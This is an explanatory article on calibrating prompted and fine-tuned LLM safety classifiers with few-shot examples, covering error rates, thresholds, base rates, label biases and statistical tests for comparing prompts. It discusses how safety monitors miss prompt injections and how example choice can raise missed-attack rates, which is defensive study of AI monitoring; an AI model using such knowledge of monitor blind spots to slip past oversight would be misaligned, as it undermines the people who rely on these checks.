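# Few-shot calibration of LLM-based safety classifiers: how labelled examples shift false-positive and false-negative rates

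## Language models as safety classifiers, and the two errors they make

A safety classifier labels a user's input or an AI system's output as safe or unsafe under a policy, the operator's written rules about what is allowed. Companies that build products on large language models use these classifiers to check requests before the main model answers them, answers before users see them, or both. The product then blocks whatever the classifier flags or sends it for closer review. The classifier is now often a language model too. An operator can make one without any training by prompting a general-purpose model with the policy and a few correctly labelled inputs. These examples affect which inputs the classifier flags, and therefore how often it stops harmless requests and how often it lets harmful ones through. Few-shot calibration means choosing the examples, and the settings around them, to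 bring both error rates to the levels the operator wants.

Checking inputs and checking outputs are different tasks, because a safe request can receive an unsafe reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's classifier of that name, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard does both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction differs between them. However, the request can still affect how it classifies the reply. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the AI's reply with a blank space and had three versions of Llama Guard classify it. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after a safe request and only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one.

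### Prompted classifiers and guard models

A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model that becomes a safety classifier through its prompt alone. An invented prompt of this kind might run:

```
Policy: Flag any input that asks for help getting into an account,
device or building without the owner's permission. Questions about
one's own property are safe.
```

Input: My neighbour is away. How do I open her back door without a key?
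Label: unsafe

Input: I lost the key to my own shed. What kind of locksmith do I need?
Label: safe

Input: How do I read my boyfriend's messages without him noticing?
Label:
```

The first word the model writes after the last "Label:" is its verdict. This is a few-shot prompt because it includes two solved cases; without them it would be zero-shot, even with the policy. The shed question is a hard negative, a safe input that resembles an unsafe one. Without it, the only solved case would pair a missing key with the label "unsafe", and the model might flag every question from a locked-out homeowner.

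A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned as a safety classifier by adjusting its weights on labelled data. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained the games company Roblox's guard model on more than 384,000 items. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that small fine-tuned classifiers need new labels and new training whenever the policy or the type of attack changes. A prompted classifier needs only a new prompt, though small edits to that prompt can change its decisions.

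Newer guard models have narrowed this gap by accepting a policy at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that reason from a policy the developer supplies, whereas older classifiers had to infer the policy from thousands of labelled items. Which approach is more accurate seems to depend on the test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled an item correctly under every supplied policy 46.3% of the time, against 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and found that a Llama Guard model performed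 much worse than its general-purpose base model, even with the full policy in the prompt. Fine-tuning on one policy can apparently make a model harder to steer to another. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models that take a policy as input.

Operators in 2026 use all of these, often in layers. *Beyond Training* (2026), an inventory of providers' safeguards, lists OpenAI's free Moderation API, a trained classifier for text and images; the use of Google's Gemini as a prompted moderation classifier; and Anthropic's classifiers for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes, in this case screenshots. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a current guard model that takes a custom policy and can either answer directly or reason first. According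 to *ConsisGuard* (2026), direct classification is efficient but gives little evidence of how the model reached its decision. A much smaller kind of classifier, the activation probe, is a linear model that takes the main model's internal states as input. In some domains, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to review. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the commercial systems work, because *Beyond Training* lists OpenAI's thresholds as proprietary and reports no public accuracy figures for Anthropic's screenshot classifiers.

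### Counting the errors

By convention, "positive" means unsafe. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe input that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe input that it passes. A false positive (FP) is a safe input that the classifier flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe input that it passes. The usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
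|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe inputs that the classifier flags |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | share of unsafe inputs that it passes |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR | share of unsafe inputs that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged inputs that are in fact unsafe |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

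Papers use different names for these error rates. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports FPR and FNR for guard models, while Jawad and colleagues call the FNR the missed-attack rate and report a "benign pass rate", which is 1 − FPR. They also stress that the two errors have different consequences. A false negative can expose the system to an attack, while a false positive mostly annoys someone with a legitimate request, so operators rarely want to minimise an average of the two.

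The FNR also takes more work to measure, because someone has to label the inputs that the classifier passed. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares several guard models on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, but annotators reviewed only the prompts that a model had flagged. The comparison therefore gives an FPR of 0.63% for the paper's own model and 16.50% for the smallest Llama Guard 3. It gives no recall for either, so a model that flagged almost nothing would score very well.

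### Score, threshold and operating point

Behind the one-word verdict there is a number. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the classifier's score for an input x is the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe":

$$s(x) = \log P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{safe} \mid x, \text{prompt})$$

A score of 0 means the model gives both labels the same probability, and a score of about 2.2 means "unsafe" is nine times as likely. The threshold is the score above which the operator flags an input. Choosing the more likely label is equivalent to using a threshold of 0, but an operator can choose a different threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more inputs, both safe and unsafe, so the FNR falls and the FPR rises or, at best, stays the same. Raising it has the opposite effect.

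The operating point is the pair of FPR and FNR that results from one prompt and one threshold, and it also depends on the inputs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the same 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 model, with its safe-or-unsafe output, on two kinds of input. On a curated set of violations, it had an FPR of 9% and an FNR of 15%. On prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, the FPR was 10% and the FNR was 46%.

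Many operators cannot set a threshold. Jawad and colleagues note that the API for Anthropic's Claude offers no token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A prompted classifier built on such a model returns only its verdict, so each prompt gives a single operating point. To reach another, the operator has to rewrite the prompt or change its examples.

### Why small false-positive rates still produce many false alarms

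Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 safe ones.

| FPR | FNR | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9,990 | 900 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 4,995 | 850 | 150 | 14.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 999 | 900 | 100 | 47.4% |

At an FPR of 1%, eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. Moving to the second row halves the false alarms but misses 50 more attacks, so it avoids roughly 100 false alarms for each extra miss. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A hundred false alarms may do little harm if a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, but they do more if it suspends a user's account. The third row uses rates from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through the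 same arithmetic for defences against deepfakes, and even at those rates more than half of the alarms are false. Plain accuracy is useless at this base rate (the share of inputs that are harmful), because a classifier that passed everything would be right 99.9% of the time.

With π for the base rate, the general relation is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

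Published precision figures mean little without the base rate of the test set. Nandwana and colleagues report that GPT-4o, used as a judge, had a recall of 90.36%, an FPR of 9.34% and an F1 of 85.61% against expert labels, which implies a precision of about 81%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 1%. Real traffic probably contains easier safe inputs than a moderation test set, so the FPR in use would likely be lower, but it would have to be far lower to raise precision to a useful level.

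Majumdar and colleagues tested Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of them unsafe, and on 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own system had already labelled, 83.7% of them unsafe. Precision was higher on the labelled posts (0.87, against 0.42 on the random ones), but so was the false-positive rate. Calculated from precision, recall and the base rates, it was roughly 75% on the labelled posts and about 2.6% on the random ones. Bluesky's system or its moderators had already misjudged the safe posts in the labelled set, and Gemma 4 flagged most of them as well. Precision stayed high only because the set contained so few safe posts.

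### What a precision-recall curve summarises

The precision-recall curve plots a classifier's precision against its recall as the threshold is lowered. The area under this curve (AUPRC) ranges from 0 to 1 and is in effect the average precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that scores every unsafe input above every safe one has an AUPRC of 1. Inan and colleagues chose this measure because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps in choosing a threshold. They could not compute it for GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities.

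AUPRC also depends on the base rate. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of unsafe inputs, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 on the traffic in the example above. F1 does too. In *Baszta*, a report on a Polish safety classifier, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) calculated that on a benchmark where 97% of the texts fall under "crime", a classifier that flags every text as crime and never flags any other category gets an F1 of 0.910 when decisions are pooled across categories.

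The area under the ROC curve also covers thresholds that no operator would choose. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 0.5% cares only about the short part of the curve at or below that rate, and two classifiers with equal areas can differ a good deal there.

AUPRC also depends only on the order of the scores, and this third limitation probably matters most for few-shot prompts. If a new labelled example raised every score by 1, AUPRC would stay the same, but at a fixed threshold the classifier would flag more safe inputs and miss fewer unsafe ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a shift of this kind in activation probes when they replaced the underlying language model but kept the probe and its threshold fixed. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve, which plots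 recall against FPR, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. This shift came from a model update rather than a change of examples, but reporting only the area would hide the change in error rates in either case.

### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, a classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies: among the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. This is confidence calibration. The common measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Liu and colleagues compute by sorting N predictions into M bins according to their confidence:

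$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. If half the predictions fall in the top bin with an average confidence of 0.97, but only 80% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085 to the ECE. The paper counts an ECE above 10% as poor, and the guard models it tested averaged more than that.

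Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean tuning a classifier to a chosen operating point, and "few-shot calibration" mostly uses the word in this second sense. For example, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) "recalibrates" a guard model to six FPRs between 0.1% and 10% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chat logs, and compares recall at each. The original guard needed an FPR of 5% to 10% to reach the recall that fine-tuned versions had at 1%.

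A classifier's calibration error does not determine its FPR or FNR. On traffic with 0.1% harmful requests, a classifier that calls every request safe with 99.9% confidence has an ECE of zero and an FNR of 100%. Conversely, a classifier with very overconfident probabilities can have exactly the FPR and FNR its operator wants, because the threshold only has to separate the scores in the right place. Górski and colleagues encountered both problems. Their model ranked unsafe texts well on an unfamiliar benchmark but gave them probabilities that were far too low, and rescaling the probabilities recovered the lost performance. But the benchmark contained almost no safe text, and thresholds fitted on it flagged every safe input as crime.

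Labelled examples can affect both kinds of calibration. Examples that push all scores up or down move the operating point. Examples that spread scores further from 0 in both directions don't change any verdict at a threshold of 0, but they make the stated probabilities more extreme, which improves calibration if the classifier was underconfident and worsens it if it was overconfident. An operator who adds examples to reduce false positives may succeed, but a stated 90% may no longer mean what it did under the old prompt.

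## How labelled examples in the prompt change the classifier's score

Adding labelled examples to a prompt does not change the model's weights. The model processes the policy, the examples and the new input as one text and computes the probabilities of the next word from all of it. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for this way of picking up a task from solved cases in the prompt.

Most experiments on in-context learning use ordinary text classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews or news topics, and their results may not carry over to safety classifiers. Several include hate-speech detection, the closest of these tasks to moderation.

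With C for the whole prompt, including its examples, the classifier's score becomes:

$$s(x; C) = \log p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, C) - \log p(\text{safe} \mid x, C)$$

The model assigns each possible next word a number called a logit, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Liu and colleagues calculate a guard model's probability of "unsafe" by using only the logits of the two label words and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the log-odds, so the score is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". If a new example raises the logit of "unsafe" by 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged, the score rises by 0.5.

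### Shift and separation

Changing the labelled examples can shift all scores up or down by about the same amount. This lowers one error rate and raises the other, exactly as changing the threshold would. Adding b to every score and keeping the threshold at t flags the same inputs as leaving the scores alone and using a threshold of t − b. Changing the examples can also move the scores of unsafe inputs further from those of safe inputs, which can lower both error rates at once.

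Suppose the scores of safe inputs follow a bell curve with mean −2, the scores of unsafe inputs follow one with mean +2, and both have a standard deviation of 1.5. With μ for the means, σ for the standard deviation and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the error rates at threshold t are:

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{safe}} - t}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{FNR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

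At a threshold of 0, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both Φ(−1.33), or 9.1%. The table compares this prompt with one that raises every score by 0.75 and one that moves each mean half a point further from the threshold.

| Prompt | Mean, safe | Mean, unsafe | FPR at threshold 0 | FNR at threshold 0 | FNR if the threshold is set for an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | +2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 15.3% |
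| Shifted | −1.25 | +2.75 | 20.2% | 3.3% | 15.3% |
| Better separated | −2.5 | +2.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% |

The original and shifted prompts have the same ROC curve, with an area of 0.970 under it. The shifted prompt catches many more attacks at threshold 0, but the original would catch just as many, with just as many false alarms, if its threshold were −0.75. The better-separated prompt has a different curve, with an area of 0.991.

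Real changes usually combine a shift in scores with a change in separation, so error rates at a single threshold can be misleading. Suppose an operator adds several hard negatives, and the mean score of safe inputs falls by 1, to −3, while the mean for unsafe inputs falls by only 0.2, to +1.8. At threshold 0, the FPR drops from 9.1% to 2.3% and the FNR rises from 9.1% to 11.5%. A pure shift that lowered the original prompt's FPR to 2.3% would have raised its FNR to 25.2%, so the new examples also improved the separation. If the operator now lowers the threshold to −0.6, both error rates are 5.5%.

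An operator who sees only verdicts cannot tell whether the separation improved unless both error rates fall by more than chance would explain. In that case it must have improved, because no threshold on the old scores could have lowered both rates. In every other case, the operator needs the scores and the full curve for both prompts, because the verdicts don't show how the old prompt would have done at an FPR of 2.3%. The operator could calculate the separation from one pair of error rates by assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, but real scores may not have that shape.

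The split into shift and separation is a simplification that fails in several ways. For example, the distance between the means affects the error rates only relative to the spread. If new examples multiplied every score by 1.25, the means would move to −2.5 and +2.5, but the standard deviation would grow to 1.875 and both error rates would stay at 9.1%.

Examples can also have local effects. A solved case about a lost shed key might lower the scores of other lost-key questions by 3 points without changing other scores. If such questions make up 2% of safe traffic, the average safe score falls by only 0.06 points, even though the classifier may have stopped flagging questions from locked-out homeowners. Some systems also choose different examples for each input. C then changes with x, so each input can have its own shift, and no single threshold can correct for all of them.

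### Three biases in early language models

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated why GPT-3's accuracy varied so much from prompt to prompt. They tested GPT-3 at three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, along with its predecessor GPT-2. These models date from 2019 and 2020, so the numbers are out of date, but the three biases the researchers identified are still the standard explanation of how a prompt can make a classifier favour one label.

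Majority label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt. In one test, the researchers put four labelled film reviews in the prompt, varied the mix of "Positive" and "Negative", and counted how often the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "Positive" on a balanced test set. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model predicted it far too often. The extreme case is a prompt with one example. On DBPedia, a set of texts on 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's topic. The bias also appeared outside classification. In a fact-retrieval task with four solved questions in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

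Given this bias, a prompt with mostly unsafe examples should raise a safety classifier's scores, increasing the FPR and lowering the FNR. An operator could easily write such a prompt by accident, because people tend to remember and collect the attacks that got through. The opposite mistake seems just as likely. An operator who adds a safe example after every complaint about a false alarm may gradually lower all the scores, and the classifier would then miss more attacks, including kinds unlike any of the examples.

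Recency bias is a tendency to favour labels that appear near the end of the prompt. With two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". With three positive reviews followed by one negative one, it still answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. In the fact-retrieval task, the model overused the first two answers in the prompt by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points and the last two by 14.3 and 16.1. Recency bias helps explain why reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. A safety classifier with this bias would flag more inputs when the last example is unsafe, which can happen when maintainers add each newly discovered attack at the bottom of the prompt.

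Common token bias comes from the model's training data, not from the examples. The model favours label names that were common in that data. DBPedia has equal numbers of texts on each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, there was a correlation of 0.67 between how common a label name is on the web and how often the model predicted it. "Safe" is a much more common word than "unsafe", so this bias should lower scores and cause more missed attacks. Liu and colleagues note that other guard models answer with "harmful" or "unharmful", or with "yes" or "no". "Harmful" is far more common than "unharmful", so with that pair the bias should raise scores. These predictions rest on word frequency alone, and a guard model's training on its own labels may well remove the effect. The bias should also stay roughly constant if the label names don't change,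 so it affects a prompted classifier's starting score more than its response to new examples.

Zhao and colleagues report that the three biases together typically produce a simple shift in the model's outputs. In their example, a film-review prompt led GPT-3 to give "Positive" too high a probability, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 made the same prompt 94% accurate. That change is a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, the same size as the one that more than doubled the FPR in the table above. The example shows that bias can act as a simple shift, but 25 reviews and one prompt are too few to show that it always does. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift from a meaningless input such as "N/A" and then removes it. Liu and colleagues found that this method also improved the confidence calibration of guard models when they classified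 user inputs, which suggests that those models have their own bias toward one label.

### A newer measurement of the lean

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, studied two more recent open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took a fixed set of examples, inserted one more, and measured how far the model's average lean towards the positive label moved. Then they repeated this with many different insertions on four two-class tasks. For each inserted example they also computed its "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label before reading it:

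$$\text{surprise}(y_j) = -\log p(y_j \mid x_j, C_{j-1})$$

Here C_{j−1} is the prompt up to that example. Among inserted examples with the same label, the more surprising ones moved the lean further towards that label. This correlation was statistically significant on all four tasks.

If this holds for safety classifiers, a hard negative would probably lower the scores of unrelated inputs, including attacks, more than an easy one would. Suppose the model gives the shed-key question a 10% probability of being safe and a request for a pancake recipe 95%. Their surprises are 2.3 and 0.05. The shed-key question is the more useful example because the model would have got it wrong, but adding it could also make the model miss more attacks. An operator who adds a hard negative to fix a false alarm should therefore check the FNR as well.

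Tan and colleagues contradict the older result on recency. They found an anti-recency bias, in which predictions leaned away from the label of the most recent example. The bias was visible with three examples and faded as the number rose to twenty. The two papers used different models and tasks, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Operators therefore can't predict the direction of the effect from the literature. With a short prompt, ending on an obvious attack might raise scores on one model and lower them on another.

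The paper's results on YouTube spam, where the labels are "truthful" and "deceptive", suggest how a shift in scores can hide better separation between the labels. For each comment, the researchers chose examples that shared words with it. As the number of examples grew from one to five, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. When they corrected for the model's estimated lean toward one label, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.8%. The extra examples had apparently added both useful information and an unhelpful lean. This is a single dataset with 392 test comments, and on most of the other tasks accuracy rose with more examples even without the correction. The correction was also a small network fitted on labelled data, so it may have done more than remove a lean.

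This correction, which varies with the examples in each prompt, raised the smaller model's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points over eight tasks with three examples each. The best correction that applied the same adjustment to every input gained 2.7 points, which fits the idea that the shift differs between inputs when their examples differ. However, three simpler methods that also estimated the lean separately for each input did no better than the fixed corrections, so the advantage may come partly from estimating the lean more accurately.

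### Do the examples teach the policy, or only the task?

The biases concern which labels appear in a prompt and where. Researchers also disagree about whether the model learns anything from the pairing of each input with its label. If it does, labelling the shed-key question "safe" can teach it where the policy's boundary between safe and unsafe lies. If it doesn't, the model learns from the example only that questions like this will come up and that the possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe".

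Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that models learn little from how the examples in a prompt are paired with their labels. They tested six language models with 16 examples per prompt, scoring the answers in two ways. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Prompts with random labels still did clearly better than prompts with no examples.

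Other changes hurt performance more. When the researchers replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, where the model predicts the label from the input, as a prompted classifier does. When they removed the input-label format, performance was about the same as with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format the answer. The model learns which input deserves which label during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

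*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published within months, argues that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J differed by as much as 80 percentage points between prompts with all labels correct and prompts with all labels wrong. In a straight-line fit of accuracy against the share of correct labels, accuracy rose by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of correct labels across 17 datasets, and by 0.815 points on hate speech. Where the labels seemed not to matter, the model was often bad at the task anyway, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

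The scoring method explains part of the disagreement. Some results in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* come from "channel" scoring, which computes how probable the input is given each label. The reply found that channel scoring makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. Safety classifiers normally use direct scoring. However, the scoring method cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Min and colleagues reported that GPT-J's classification performance dropped by nearly 10% under channel scoring when every label was wrong. They also found a gap of almost 14 points between correct and random labels on one financial dataset.

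Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as verdicts. They tested LLaMA and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels made the predicted probabilities worse in almost every case where the model had been better than guessing, even when accuracy barely changed. On hate speech, the average log-likelihood of the correct label fell by 0.18 for the smallest Llama 2 model and by 0.34 for the largest. Kossen et al. suggest that the earlier paper missed this because it measured only verdicts, stopped at 16 examples, included just one model above 20 billion parameters, and used some tasks on which the models were close to guessing. The first reason is the most relevant here, because a set of examples can change the scores considerably before it changes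 many verdicts at a threshold of 0, and an operator who uses a different threshold will notice the change.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have known from training. They asked models to identify who had written each message in a private exchange between two of the paper's authors. Accuracy rose well above chance as they added examples, so the models must have learned from the pairing of messages and labels. However, when the labels in the prompt contradicted what a model had learned in pre-training, performance stopped improving before the model had fully adopted the new labels. Examples closer to the input also had more influence than earlier ones.

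None of this settles whether correct labels improve the separation or only prevent a bad shift. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) provide the best evidence in *Overthinking the Truth*. On two-class tasks, they counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right label a higher probability than that label's median probability across the dataset. A uniform shift moves the median along with every score, so it cannot change the result. With correct labels, GPT-J averaged 65.5% over 14 datasets, several of them about hate speech or similar content, but it averaged only 37.4% when the examples consistently gave each class another class's label. Random labels lowered accuracy by about half as much. The labels must therefore change the order in which the model ranks inputs, and with it the separation.

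The same paper traces part of the effect inside the model. A language model processes text in successive layers, and prompts with correct and incorrect labels gave similar results up to a certain layer, then diverged sharply. The researchers identified attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, which focus on earlier examples of the same class as the current input and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the performance gap between correct and incorrect prompts by an average of 38.9% and hardly affected performance with correct labels. If safety classifiers work in a similar way, an example should mostly affect inputs that resemble it, a local effect that the split between shift and separation leaves out.

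### How model size and instruction tuning affect the answer

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They distinguish task recognition, in which the examples help the model identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels. In their experiments with three model families, recognition alone gave reasonable results but did not improve with model size or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

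On this account, how much an operator's labels matter depends on the policy. If a policy uses "unsafe" in roughly its everyday sense, recognition may be enough, and a few clear examples would provide most of the benefit. A policy that departs from common usage requires task learning. For instance, a supplier of locksmiths' tools might want to allow detailed questions about picking locks, and the examples would then have to override the model's default sense of "unsafe".

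Larger models follow the labels in the examples more closely. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels of the examples in two-class tasks, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels most of the time. The researchers also replaced the label names with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. On a hate-speech dataset, an older version of OpenAI's Codex model did no better than chance with these labels, while a newer one scored above 80%. The exact figures are rough because each dataset had only 100 test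 items, but gaps this large are not due to chance.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, can weaken its ability to follow reversed labels. This matters because most prompted classifiers run on instruction-tuned models. In the same paper, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models, which had only pre-training, fell to as low as 31% when all labels were reversed, while that of their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The instruction-tuned versions were better at learning the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", but they relied more on the ordinary meaning of real words. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the ability to follow reversed ones.

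For the supplier of locksmiths' tools, this suggests that examples alone may not get a chat model to label lock-picking questions "safe", because that word already has a strong meaning for the model. Neutral label names such as "A" and "B", each defined in the policy, might work better, but these experiments didn't test them on a safety classifier, and they would lose the benefit of recognition. Reversing every label is a much harsher test than moving the boundary for one kind of question, so these results probably overstate how hard it would be to get a model to follow an ordinary policy exception.

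Small models still seem to have trouble with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when the examples in the prompt had reversed labels, small models followed the reversal 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. This is about what guessing would produce, so the models had neither kept the ordinary meaning of the labels nor adopted the new one. Operators of small models should be especially wary of policies that redefine familiar words.

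Reasoning models raise a further difficulty, because the score itself becomes harder to define. A model of this kind writes out a chain of reasoning, r, before its verdict, and the same input can lead to different chains on different runs. The probability of "unsafe" is an average over all of them:

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, C) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, C)\; p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, C, r)$$

Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the verdict is almost certain, so the logits of the label words at that point mostly reflect what the model has just written. To estimate the score, an operator would have to run the same input many times. If 14 of 20 runs end in "unsafe", the estimated probability is 0.7 and the score is about 0.85, with a wide margin of error. The examples now act mainly through the reasoning, where the model can explicitly compare the new input with a solved case. This might weaken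 a lean that comes only from the count or order of the labels, or the lean might influence which comparisons the model makes. GPT-3 was measured answering without reasoning first, so those measurements don't show which happens. An operator can test this by changing the balance and order of the labels while keeping the inputs to be judged the same.

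## Testing whether examples help: results with and without them

The effect of labelled examples depends on the model, the policy and the examples, so an operator has to measure it on the classifier they plan to use. They can do this by running the prompt with and without the examples on the same inputs and comparing the errors. Published comparisons on safety classifiers often omit either the false-positive or the false-negative rate, or use a baseline that already contains examples.

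### Running both prompts on the same inputs

The operator collects safe and unsafe inputs, labels them under the policy, and freezes this test set before writing the few-shot prompt. None of the test inputs may appear among the examples, and near-copies distort the results almost as much. If the prompt shows one attack built from a template and the test set contains ten more from the same template, the few-shot prompt will score better than it would against new attacks.

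The operator classifies every test input twice, once with the examples in the prompt and once without them, keeping the model version, policy text, label names and threshold the same. The operator reports the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate separately, because accuracy can improve while one of them gets worse. If the operator edits the examples after seeing the results, the next comparison needs new test inputs.

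Two checks prevent misleading results. Hosted models sometimes give different verdicts on the same input, so it helps to run the zero-shot prompt twice and count how many verdicts change between runs. The operator should also count answers that are neither "safe" nor "unsafe". Inan and colleagues gave the untuned Llama 2 model a zero-shot moderation prompt, got only malformed answers, and set its AUPRC to zero. Examples could greatly improve such a model's results just by showing it the answer format, and an operator could probably get the same benefit by restricting the output to the two label words.

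### McNemar's test

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 safe inputs and the two prompts treat them as follows:

| | Few-shot flags | Few-shot passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot flags** | 20 | 30 |
| **Zero-shot passes** | 10 | 940 |

The zero-shot prompt wrongly flags 50 inputs and the few-shot prompt 30, so the examples lower the FPR from 5% to 3%. To find out whether chance could explain this, the operator can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 960 inputs on which the prompts agree. If the prompts were equally prone to false alarms, each of the 40 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b for the inputs that only the zero-shot prompt flags and c for those that only the few-shot prompt flags, the statistic is:

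$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{40} = 10$$

If the two prompts had the same FPR, the probability of a statistic at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.002. An exact calculation of how often 40 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10 gives almost the same answer. Treating the two runs as if they had used different inputs would give a p-value of about 0.02, because that method includes the variation in how hard the inputs are. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in FPR runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

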